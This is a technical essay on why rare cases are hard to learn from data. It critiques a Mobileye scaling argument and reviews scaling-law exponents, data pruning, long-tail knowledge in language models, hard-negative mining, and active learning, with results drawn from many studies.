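In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that common cases harm rare ones in real training, though they don't in the memorising model. They write for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and they criticise end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions by imitating people. Mobileye sells a rival approach, and the article refers readers to it at the end.

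The argument starts from ordinary scenes with several right answers. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may wait or overtake, but the training data records only what the driver did. Each recorded choice nudges the network towards that option, even if the network already gives both options the right probability. The nudges cancel on average but leave a random drift. After T training steps, this drift is about √(T/d) in the direction that matters for a particular rare case, where d is the number of input dimensions.

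A rare case with probability p gives a consistent nudge each time it appears, adding up to about p·T. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p·√(T·d), and it reaches 1 only when T is about 1/(d·p²). A case that is ten times rarer needs 100 times the training, where the memorising learner would need ten times. Combined with a Zipf distribution, this halves the exponent to (β−1)/(2β):

| β | Data for a tenfold cut if one sighting is enough | Data for a tenfold cut with noise from common cases |
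|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The algebra is right, but it may not apply to every rare case. A training set needs about 1/p examples to include a case even once, and 1/(d·p²) is larger than that only if p is below 1/d. With 1,000 dimensions, noise is the bottleneck only for cases rarer than one in 1,000. Most of the tail that a carmaker worries about is rarer than that, so the argument still applies to it.

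A more serious problem is that, in the solution network described in the article's own appendix, common scenes do not activate the neurons (the network's small computing units) that handle rare cases. An inactive neuron of this type receives no update, so the noise cannot reach it. The argument may apply early in training, while common and rare cases still share neurons, but the article does not work out how long that stage lasts or report any training runs.

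*LongTail-Swap* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It tested language models on rare words after training on either 10 million or 100 million words. A word that occurs five times in the larger collection is mixed with ten times as much other text as a word that occurs five times in the smaller one, so if the noise argument is right, models should learn it less well. On average, they learned such words better, apparently because the extra text taught them more about the contexts in which rare words occur. In this experiment, the help from common data outweighed any noise it added, though small language models are very different from cars.

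### The figure of 10^20

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that with an exponent as low as 0.1, cutting error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data. They cite the "Chinchilla law" as having an exponent below 0.1.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the Chinchilla law to the results of more than 400 language models. Its exponent for data is 0.28, so a hundredfold cut in the data-dependent part of the loss takes about 14 million times as much data, not 10^20 times.

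Later fits are even steeper. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from a published plot and got an exponent of 0.366. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.353 on a different collection of web text.

In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found an exponent of 0.095, which may be the number the Mobileye article refers to. Their formula has no floor, although they note that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. If a curve is already bending towards a floor, a formula without one can fit it only with a lower exponent.

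| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.095 | 30 billion times | 10^21 times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 3,700 times | 14 million times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 685 times | 470,000 times |
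| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 540 times | 290,000 times |

The last three rows refer only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a lot of text. For the Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of about 1.94. Of this, 1.69 is a floor that neither more data nor a larger model can lower, and only 0.16 comes from limited data, so no amount of data would cut the total a hundredfold.

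Extrapolating any of these formulas by a factor of 290,000 is risky anyway. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

A weaker version of the Mobileye claim still holds. If driving followed the most favourable of these curves, a hundredfold improvement from random collection alone would require 290,000 times the data a car company has now, which no company can collect. But every exponent in the table comes from text, so driving may not follow these curves.

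### Choosing the data

All of these curves apply when new examples arrive at random. Targeted data collection instead selects which examples to add, in the hope that choosing them well will make the curve steeper.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) give the best-known argument that selecting training examples can make error fall faster than random sampling does. They studied data pruning, in which developers rank the examples in a large pool by difficulty and train on only some of them. Their mathematical analysis concerns a perceptron, a simple one-layer network, learning to copy another perceptron. With random examples, its error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If developers keep a fixed share of the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/n again. If they shrink that share as the pool grows,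 the error keeps falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

Which examples to keep also depends on how much data there is. With a small pool, keeping the hardest examples does worse than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easy ones, because the model has not yet learned the basics. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples in an image classifier. They also found that error fell faster than a power law on three image collections, including ImageNet, a standard benchmark. When they compared ten ways of scoring difficulty on ImageNet, most worked poorly at that scale, and the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image.

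Ayed and Hayou (2023) are much less optimistic in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*. They examined methods that score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones, as most methods in use do. When these methods keep 30 percent of the data or less, they tend to do worse than a random selection of the same size, because the selected examples no longer resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Under fairly general conditions, the resulting loss of accuracy persists even with unlimited data. This is a problem for the exponential result, which depends on keeping an ever smaller share of the data.

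Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to spend part of the budget, 10 percent in one test, on randomly chosen examples. This helped on toy problems and looked promising on images, but they don't claim that it reliably beats random selection or the power law.

Even perfect selection is limited by the pool of examples that developers must first collect, and this limit matters more for rare cases. The exponential curve counts only the examples they keep. An extension of Hutter's model shows the difference. Suppose a team could recognise every new case in its pool and label exactly one example of each. A pool of M examples contains about M^(1/β) different cases, so for β = 2 a tenfold cut in error would take only ten times as many labelled examples. The pool would still have to be 100 times larger, because the team can't select a case that isn't in it. Selecting examples well, as in active learning, reduces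 the labels and computing time needed, but it doesn't replace collecting enough data for rare cases to appear.

### Rare facts and concepts

Researchers can test this directly in language models by counting how often a fact occurs in public training data and then asking the models about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

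Image models have the same weakness. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts appear in four collections of captioned images and compared the counts with performance on 17 classification benchmarks, two retrieval benchmarks, and image generation. "Zero-shot" means handling a concept without specific training on it. The paper concludes that performance on a concept depends on how often it appeared in the original training data, and that each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of data.

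Some facts are so rare that memorising the training set would not be enough to learn them all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a private person's may appear only once, in an obituary. By the Good–Turing estimate, if, say, 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that always answers will get at least about 20% of them wrong. It can avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know.

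*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes an earlier version of the argument, using posts about who did what, when and where as an example. If half of these posts describe events recorded nowhere else, a model whose confidence matches the true frequencies will invent about half of the events it describes in such posts. But other works repeatedly cite the titles of published articles, so statistics alone does not force a model to invent references.

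Models still invent references, most often on obscure topics. Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The smallest model tested gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years.

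### Larger models, retrieval and synthetic data

Making models larger helps, though the benefit moves along the tail gradually. Smith and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly recalled papers with a median of 2,419 citations, while one with 405 billion got down to a median of 806. To score 0.90 on rural school dropout, they estimate, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. (Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is a loose one.)

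*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that scale mainly improves models' knowledge of frequent facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and its results suggest that the gains are instead mainly on facts at the edge of what models of a given size can hold. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 percentage points on the best-known tier, where most models already did well, 30 points on the fourth tier and 2 on the rarest. On the rarest tier, the leading models answered 22 to 28 percent of questions correctly, partly by lucky guesses.

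Better training methods have not changed this. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement in the number of facts that a model of a given size knows. But on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions where reasoning helps, models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month. A proposed explanation is that reasoning is a general procedure, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, whereas the founding year of an obscure museum can't be inferred from other facts and has to be stored separately.

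Rare situations on the road are probably less isolated from one another than facts such as founding years. A car that has learned to stop for people behind parked vans can use much of what it learned when they are behind a skip. The results on rare facts are close to a worst case for learning from data, in which each repair fixes only one case, so they may carry over only partly to other failures.

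Retrieval can help a model answer questions about rare facts. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that this makes accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training, and Smith and colleagues recommend it for the rarest topics. It also makes errors easier to fix, because a team can add a missing document without retraining the model. Retrieval works only if someone has written the answer down and the search finds it.

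Smith and colleagues expect targeted training data to help most on topics that a model almost knows, because a modest amount could be enough for the model to learn them. They did not train any models to test this. In their fit, making a model ten times larger helps it on a topic as much as having about 1,600 times as many papers on that topic. This comparison probably understates the benefit of targeted data, because new papers mostly add new facts, whereas a developer would repeat the facts that the model gets wrong.

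Developers can also have a language model write the missing data, but models are poor at supplying what they don't know. When Li had GPT-5 write questions for the benchmark, about 82 percent fell into the two best-known tiers, regardless of the difficulty requested. Most of the harder questions had to come from outside databases. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the related danger that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose rare patterns. Synthetic data is more useful once somebody has found the rare case, as Feng and colleagues had with their rare types of error.

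## Hard-negative mining

Hard-negative mining finds some of a model's errors automatically, and it is cheapest where developers can get new examples without paying anyone to label them. Pedestrian detection is the standard case. Older detectors slid a rectangular window across a photograph, at every position and many sizes, and decided for each window whether it contained a person. To mine hard negatives, the developers of such a detector go through four steps:

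1. They train a first version on windows that contain a pedestrian and a small random sample of windows that don't.
2. They run it over photographs with no pedestrians in them. Every detection is then a false alarm, so nobody has to check it.
3. They add the false alarms to the training set, labelled "not a person".
4. They retrain the detector, and can then go back to step 2.

Hard-negative mining is worth the trouble because background windows vastly outnumber windows containing people. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues note in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010) that one photograph can yield about 100,000 windows. A detector that wrongly accepts one background window in 1,000 would therefore raise about 100 false alarms per photograph. Adding random background to the training set helps little, because most of it is sky, road or wall, which even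 a poor detector rejects. If one background window in 10,000 looks like a person, a random sample of 10,000 contains one such window on average, while a full scan of 100 photographs covers about 1,000.

### From face detectors to a proof

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces hard-negative mining to face detectors that Sung and Poggio built in the mid-1990s, when researchers called it bootstrapping. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used it to train neural networks in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* because they found it hard to hand-pick a set of images that represented everything other than faces. Dalal and Triggs applied it to pedestrian detection in 2005, and their detector won the PASCAL object detection challenge in 2006.

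Felzenszwalb and colleagues worked out what the procedure converges to for support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to separate two classes with a clear margin on either side of the boundary. A window is hard if it falls on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin. In each round, the algorithm trains on a small working set of windows, may discard easy ones, and adds hard ones from the full pool.

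They proved that the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds, and that the final model is exactly the one that training on the whole pool would have produced. Windows outside the margin add nothing to the error that training minimises, so leaving them out does not change the answer. For this type of model, then, mining saves a great deal of computing but can't do better than training on everything in the pool. (In practice, the team stopped after a fixed number of rounds.)

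### Choosing by loss

The proof does not cover deep neural networks, and the procedure is poorly suited to them. These networks learn in hundreds of thousands of small steps, and pausing to search many images between steps would slow training dramatically. Shrivastava and colleagues' version, online hard example mining, searches within each step. Each step takes about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, and the network computes its loss, or error, on each region. Where several regions overlap heavily, the method keeps only the one with the highest loss, so that one mistake doesn't count many times. The network then learns only from the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. Because the ranking uses loss alone, it can pick out objects that the network misses as well as background that it mistakes for objects.

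The team tested two networks on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of objects. They scored each network by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Regions used in each training step | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 128, with background chosen at random | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| 128, with background chosen from regions that partly overlap an object | 59.6 | 67.2 |
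| 2,048, easy and hard | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| The 128 hardest | 62.0 | 69.9 |

Mining beat random selection by 4.8 points on the smaller network and 2.4 on the larger one. On MS COCO, a larger and harder benchmark, it raised the score from 19.7 to 22.6. Training on the hardest 128 regions also worked better than training on 2,048 mixed ones, so for neural networks, selection improves results as well as saving computation. The network trained on hard examples ended with the lowest average loss over all the regions in its training images, which suggests that it had simply learned the same pool more thoroughly.

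The comparison somewhat favours mining, because a step with mining took about 70 percent longer, yet all the networks except those trained on larger batches ran for the same number of steps with similar settings. Random selection might have closed part of the gap if it had been given the same computing time.

### Near misses in text search

Developers now routinely use hard negatives to train the embedding models behind text search. An embedding model turns the question and each passage in a collection into a list of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A hard negative is a passage that resembles an answer but isn't one. If the question is how long to boil an egg, a passage about how long eggs keep in the fridge is a hard negative, and a passage about tax law is an easy one.

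*Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) compared several sources of hard negatives on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages. It trained an embedding model with 600 million parameters, using negatives from stronger retrieval models. The main score for each question is 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, or zero if that passage falls outside the first ten. With negatives from GTR-Large, the average score rose from 0.317 to 0.379. The baseline seems to be the model as released, so some of the gain may come from training on MS MARCO rather than from the hard negatives.

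The share of correct passages that appeared in the first 1,000 results barely moved, from 97.99 to 98.01 percent. Negatives from the other strong models gave the same pattern. The model improved by better ordering the passages it could already find, while about 2 percent of correct passages remained outside the first 1,000. This makes sense, since a hard negative trains the model to lower a wrong passage that ranks too high, but does little to raise a correct one from below 1,000th.

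The source of the negatives also affects what the model learns. Taking the top results of a keyword search biases the negatives towards passages that share exact words with the question, as *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out. A method called ANCE searches with the model being trained and repeats the search as the model changes. This keeps the negatives matched to the model's current mistakes, but the searches take a lot of computation.

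*NGAME* (Dahiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) finds hard negatives faster. It tags items such as web pages with the right labels out of as many as 85 million. The method groups similar items into the same training batch, so that the correct labels for one item serve as hard negatives for its neighbours, with no separate search. On a data set with 240 million training examples, refreshing the negatives once took under an hour, compared with four hours for ANCE.

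### Correct answers labelled as wrong

A pedestrian detector's false alarms are certain to be wrong if the photographs contain no people. Text collections offer no such certainty. For MS MARCO, an assessor looked at a few passages from an existing search system and marked the relevant ones, and developers treat all the others as wrong answers. Some of these are correct, and researchers call them false negatives. (Elsewhere the term usually means a case that a model misses. Here the error is in the label.)

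Hard-negative mining makes false negatives, passages that answer the question but aren't marked as answers, more common. A passage chosen at random from millions almost never answers the question, but mining picks the unmarked passages that look most like answers, and some of them are. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for false negatives in seven training sets, then rechecked the flagged questions with GPT-4o, a stronger model. The paper's counts imply that about 67 percent of MS MARCO questions had at least one false negative among roughly 25 hard negatives, although the text gives the figure as 56 percent. In a training set built from scientific papers, the share was about 3 percent.

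One question in the training data asks when the world's premier ice hockey league was established. A passage labelled correct gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded, while a passage labelled wrong gives the right answer, 1917. Training on this example teaches the model to prefer the wrong year.

The team then trained models on several versions of the data. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model ranks relevant passages near the top.

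| Treatment of the false negatives | E5 model, 16 test collections | E5 model, the 7 collections unlike its training data | Qwen2.5-7B model, 16 test collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 |
| Drop every question that has one | 0.506 | 0.423 | not reported |
| Drop only the passages | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as correct | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 |

Relabelling worked best, and helped most on unfamiliar collections. The average gain was modest, though, and the E5 model's scores rose on nine of the 16 collections, fell on six and stayed the same on one. GPT-4o is also a fallible judge. Its agreement with human assessors on a sample of 670 pairs was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Weaker judges may produce worse training data because they relabel more negatives as correct. In *ARHN* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters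 relabelled 3.1 negatives per question, while one with 32 billion relabelled 1.6.

Filtering out likely false negatives is cheaper. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers searching images of pages, uses a common rule that a passage can serve as a negative only if its similarity to the question is less than 95 percent of the known answer's. If the known answer scores 0.80, the rule discards every other passage that scores 0.76 or above. Thakur and colleagues object that the rule applies one threshold to every question, although false negatives do not always score that high. The rule also discards real near misses, including wrong passages that the model ranks above the right one, which are the errors a team would most like to fix.

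### Results for rare cases

Average scores like these are weak evidence about rare failures, and most of the gain probably comes from fixing common ones. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) mined thousands of false alarms from unlabelled video and found that a few types of object caused a large share of them. The paper suggests this concentration could explain why the mined examples helped so much. Adams found the same concentration in IBM's software.

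Further passes add fewer and fewer new examples, as *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019) found when training a model to match names in a text to the people, places or things they refer to. Shrivastava and colleagues write that developers of early neural networks and decision trees usually made only one pass.

A pass that finds nothing new shows only that the model handles this pool. Ten thousand street photographs contain about a billion windows, but if a confusing object, such as a particular statue, appears in one street photograph in 100,000, there is a 90 percent chance that the pool doesn't include it. To find such a failure, developers need a larger pool or another method, such as asking people to write or stage inputs that fool the model.

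The four-step procedure also cannot find missed pedestrians, because it searches only photographs that contain no pedestrians. For a car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than a false alarm. Mined negatives can even make misses more common, because a detector that learns to reject things resembling people may reject some people too. This happened in some cases in the 2018 video study. Adding hard positives, which are objects the detector had missed, reduced misses in that study but caused some new false alarms.

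Hard-negative mining can also bias a model against rare things. *Entities as Retrieval Signals* (2026) examined a system that ranks news articles by the people, places and organisations they mention. Nearly half of the mined negatives were relevant to some other query, and they appeared in a median of 7 documents, compared with 84 for random negatives. The paper warns that a model trained on the mined negatives may learn to treat rarity as a sign of irrelevance.

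Cleaning the data carries a similar risk. Hard examples are not always rare, but neural networks learn common classes first and tend to mistake rare ones for them. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that a high loss therefore does not reliably separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. A team that deletes high-loss examples as probable labelling errors may also delete some of its rare examples.

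Few studies of mining report results in enough detail to check for any of this. Shrivastava and colleagues give scores for each of the 20 kinds of object. On the larger network, mining raised 18 of the scores compared with the partial-overlap rule (bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5) and lowered two (aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2). They call the reason for the uneven gains an open question. But kinds of object are much broader than failure modes, and a rise in the score for bottles could come entirely from ordinary bottles. *Hard Negative Mining for Domain-Specific Retrieval in Enterprise Systems* (2025) reports results separately for short and long documents, which is useful for a company's search engine, but document length doesn't measure rarity.

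Studies that do separate rare classes mostly change how negatives are sampled or weighted, without searching for the model's own errors. *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (2021) found a trade-off in which negatives drawn from the same training batch improved results on rare labels, while negatives drawn uniformly from all labels improved results on common ones. Rare labels seldom appear in a batch, so they are seldom used as negatives, and training lowers their scores less.

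*Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020) reduces the weight of rare categories when they serve as negatives. On a benchmark with 1,230 object categories, average precision rose from 7.9 to 14.4 for categories with ten or fewer training images and fell from 22.8 to 22.6 for the most frequent ones. Rare categories benefited from reducing the influence of negatives, which hard-negative mining generally increases.

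The closest thing to a direct test is *NGAME*, where many labels have fewer than ten training examples. Dahiya and colleagues broke down its advantage over earlier methods by label frequency, and rare labels accounted for a significant part of it. However, *NGAME* also makes fuller use of each label's text, which they say helps labels with few examples, so the result does not show how much of the gain on rare labels came from hard-negative mining.

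## Active learning for rare cases

Hard-negative mining takes the least work when nobody has to label the new examples. More often a person has to supply each label, and the pool of unlabelled data is far too large to label in full. Active learning, which uses the current model to select the examples people label next, suits this situation.

The most common way to choose examples to label is uncertainty sampling, which starts with the ones the model is least sure about. For a yes-or-no question, those are the examples to which the model assigns a probability closest to 50 percent.

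### A threshold on a line

Suppose each example is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally common, and the right answer is "yes" above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. If a team labels 1,000 random numbers, the closest ones on either side of the threshold will typically be about 0.001 away from it. The team doesn't know where the threshold lies between them, so it will misjudge around 0.1 percent of new cases.

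Uncertainty sampling amounts to a binary search here. The team labels 0.5 first. If the answer is "yes", the threshold must be lower, so the team labels 0.25 next, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. Narrowing it to 0.01 percent takes 13 or 14 labels in total, compared with about 10,000 if the points are chosen at random.

Active learning can also require far fewer labels than random selection for classifiers that separate data with a straight boundary. For data with d measurements per example, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, give the number of labels needed for an error of ε as proportional to d/ε with random selection and to d·log(1/ε) with active learning. If error fell this quickly with active learning on real problems, the slow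 power-law improvement of large networks would hardly matter.

### Noise and imperfect models

A binary search relies on every answer being right. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, a ten-step search has a 40 percent chance of using at least one wrong label, and a single one is enough to send the search permanently into the wrong half. Having several people label each point mostly solves this, but it takes a few times as many labels.

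Cases that are close to a toss-up are a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of all cases are ambiguous, and "yes" is right for 51 percent of them. Telling reliably which way they lean takes about 10,000 labels from this group, because a poll of that size has a margin of error of about one percentage point. An active learner can take all its labels from this group, while random sampling needs 100,000 labels to get 10,000 from it. If the lean were half as strong, both methods would need four times as many labels, so the saving would still be tenfold.

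If the best available model has an error rate of ν, active learning can need on the order of (ν/ε)² labels to come within ε of that rate, however well the examples are chosen. Random sampling needs on the order of ν/ε², so active learning reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν. This lower bound also applies when the labels are perfect but no model of the chosen type can fit them, as when a curved border separates two groups and the model can only draw straight lines. The errors that remain have the same effect as noise.

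Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, put constants on this for logistic regression, a standard classifier with a straight boundary. When the model gives a case the probability p, the information in its label is proportional to p(1 − p). At the boundary that is 1/4. Averaged over random cases, it lies between half the model's final error rate and the whole of it, provided that the model's probabilities are right on average. Dividing one by the other puts the saving between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error):

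| Error rate with unlimited data | Labels needed with random choice, relative to uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 2 times |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 1% | 25 to 50 times |
| 0.1% | 250 to 500 times |

The formula also assumes that the data are symmetric about the boundary and the labelling budget is very large. Mussmann and Liang tested the general idea on 21 real datasets with 1,000 labels each. The saving tended to be larger where the final error was lower (correlation 0.79), and was at least threefold wherever the error was below 10 percent.

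This result may not extend to rare cases, even though a classifier for something very rare has the low error rate that the result favors. The theory assumes that an initial random sample has already roughly located the boundary. The experiments left out datasets on which logistic regression beat a constant guess by less than 1 percent. That excludes any problem whose rarer class makes up less than 1 percent of cases, because a constant guess is already more than 99 percent accurate there.

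### Finding the first example

If a rare case makes up one in every 100,000 examples, a team that labels 100,000 examples at random will find one on average, but has a 37 percent chance of finding none.

On the line from 0 to 1, such a case is an interval 0.00001 wide in which the answer is "yes", with "no" on both sides. Binary search can't be used until someone has found a point inside the interval, because a "no" doesn't show which direction the interval is in. Nearly all the labeling goes into finding that first example, since the team can then search for each end separately and locate both to within 1 percent of the interval's width with fewer than 50 further labels.

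Uncertainty sampling doesn't reduce that cost much. A model trained only on ordinary cases won't necessarily give an unfamiliar one a probability near 50 percent, and may classify it as ordinary with full confidence. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for the finding that active learning with few initial labels can do worse than random choice.

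Another option is to pay people to look for examples instead of labelling what the model selects. Attenberg and Provost developed this approach at AdSafe Media, a company that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages, and described it in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), a working paper that became *Why label when you can search?* (2010). Only between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages were objectionable, depending on the category, but a person with a search engine can find hate speech in minutes.

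They compared the methods on six collections of text, with 20 to 200 ordinary documents for each target document. Searching improved the classifier much faster than uncertainty sampling. In another test, with 10,000 ordinary pages per target page, neither random choice nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single target page in 10,000 labels.

Uncertainty sampling did well at first on a collection of newsgroup posts, then stalled. Attenberg and Provost tracked where the rare posts stood in the model's ranking and found that whole groups of them stayed among the posts the model confidently classified as ordinary. Uncertainty sampling didn't select those groups for labelling until the uncertain posts had run out. A long tail of failure modes would presumably have many such groups.

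Searching was better value on this collection until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In the company's experience, finding each of the first few hundred pages cost only about twice as much as labelling one. The best results came from searching first and switching to uncertainty sampling once the gains from searching tailed off.

The searching was simulated, though, by a program that drew examples at random from a pool with known labels, whereas real searchers find the examples they can think of. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this, and warn that a test set gathered by keyword has the same gaps as the training set, which makes the model look better than it is. Searching also requires someone to know already that the failure mode exists.

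### Starting from a pretrained model

A network trained on general text or images can make a cold start easier, because it already places similar things close together. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, used this to look for pairs of Quora questions that mean the same thing. Their pool held 38 billion pairs, of which about one in 300,000 was a match. They first labelled the 2,048 pairs whose two questions had the most similar representations in BERT, a pretrained language model. They then retrained the model and selected more pairs to label in each of nine further rounds, until they had 232,100 labels.

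The table gives the results. Average precision is higher when a model ranks true matches above other pairs.

| How they chose the 232,100 pairs | Matches found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 2.8% |
| The most similar pairs according to the original BERT | 16,422 | 25.1% |
| The likeliest matches according to the retrained model | 103,181 | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% |

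Uncertainty sampling needed only 16,640 labels to outperform the best method that did not involve retraining, which used all 232,100. Part of the benefit came from the non-matches that uncertainty sampling selected. A model trained on every match in the pool and an equal number of random non-matches reached only 22.2 percent. Near misses evidently matter here, as they do in hard-negative mining.

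The labels came from an existing dataset, and the team counted every pair that the dataset didn't link as a non-match. Some of those pairs were real matches, so the true precision is higher than the table shows. A bigger concern is that duplicate questions are unusually easy to search for, because the task is almost defined by similarity. But the gain was also large on a second task, finding sentences that answer a question, where average precision rose from 1.3 to 20.1 percent.

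Coleman and colleagues tested active learning on images, using 611 concepts that each appeared in 0.002 to 0.2 percent of a collection. To save computation, they ranked only the nearest neighbours of images that already had labels. With 2,000 labels per concept on ImageNet, uncertainty sampling reached an average precision of 0.695, compared with 0.436 for random choice and 0.699 for labelling all 640,000 images. Restricting the ranking to neighbours reduced accuracy by almost nothing. On a collection of 10 billion images, it cut each round of selection from minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores to seconds on one machine.

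However, each search started with five known examples. For a concept that appears in one image in 50,000, finding five by random labelling would take about 250,000 labels, or 125 times the budget. The method also worked better for concepts whose images cluster tightly, such as "monster truck", than for scattered ones such as "electric blue". A failure mode defined by its cause, like failing to stop for public service vehicles, may also be scattered, because a fire engine and a school bus don't look much alike.

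### Rare or merely hard

A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar cases or because the case is ambiguous, and more data helps only with the first problem. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes work at the driverless car company Waymo that separated rare cases from hard (ambiguous) ones. For a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, a flatbed trailer is rare, whereas a distant car is hard because it returns only a handful of laser points.

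The team trained a detector on a tenth of the Waymo Open Dataset and treated the rest as unlabelled. It then tried several ways of choosing 1,268 vehicles to label, about 3 percent of what remained. In one, the team trained five detectors and picked the vehicles on which they disagreed most. In another, it estimated how sparsely populated the region around each vehicle was in the detector's internal representation. The team also tried both methods without hard vehicles, defined as those that had 200 or fewer laser points or were at least 50 metres away. Vehicles over 7 metres long stood in for rare ones.

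| How the team chose vehicles | Share over 7 metres |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard vehicles | 24.6% |
| Thinly populated region | 30.6% |
| Thinly populated region, without hard vehicles | 31.9% |

Discarding hard vehicles nearly doubled the share of large vehicles found through disagreement. Retraining the detector on vehicles chosen for rarity raised its score for large vehicles to 31 percent above that of a conventional method that used automatic labels for the unlabelled data.

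Jiang and colleagues also ranked vehicles by how badly the detector had done on them, which requires the true labels. The ranking mostly picked hard vehicles, and training on them didn't help, even though this should be the ideal form of targeted data collection. A list of a model's failures is therefore a poor guide to what data to collect unless someone first removes the failures that data can't fix. Those failures still occur on the road and need another remedy, such as better sensors or slower driving.

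The same problem can cancel the benefit of active learning. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection methods with five models on four sets of questions about images, and found little or no improvement over random choice. In VQA-2, the best known of the four, models failed to learn 25 to 30 percent of the training examples. Many of these examples required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car, which the models could not do. Others required outside knowledge. The selection methods picked these questions first and moved on to learnable ones only as the unlearnable ones ran low.

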